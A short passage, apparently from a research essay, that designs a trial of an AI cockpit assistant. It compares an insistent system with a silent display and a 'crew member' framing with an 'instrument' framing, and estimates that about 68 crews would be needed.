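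The trial could test the two sides of the teammate debate separately. Half the crews would have an AI system that asks for an acknowledgement and becomes more insistent if it gets none, and the other half would see the same information on a silent display. Within each half, instructors would introduce the system to some crews as a crew member and to others as an instrument. Comparing the two halves would test whether CRM's methods work for a machine, and comparing the two introductions would test whether calling the system a crew member changes how far people trust it.

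Such a trial is feasible. Line audits found that crews missed or did not act on about 45 percent of their errors. By the formula used earlier for crashes, detecting a drop to 30 percent would require about 160 planted mistakes in each half of the trial. If each crew faced eight, and results within a crew were modestly correlated (an intracluster correlation of 0.1), the trial would need about 34 crews in each half, or 68 in total. The same crews would also face eight events in which the AI was wrong. To inform a decision about single-pilot flying, the researchers would need further groups, some with one pilot and the AI and others with two human pilots.
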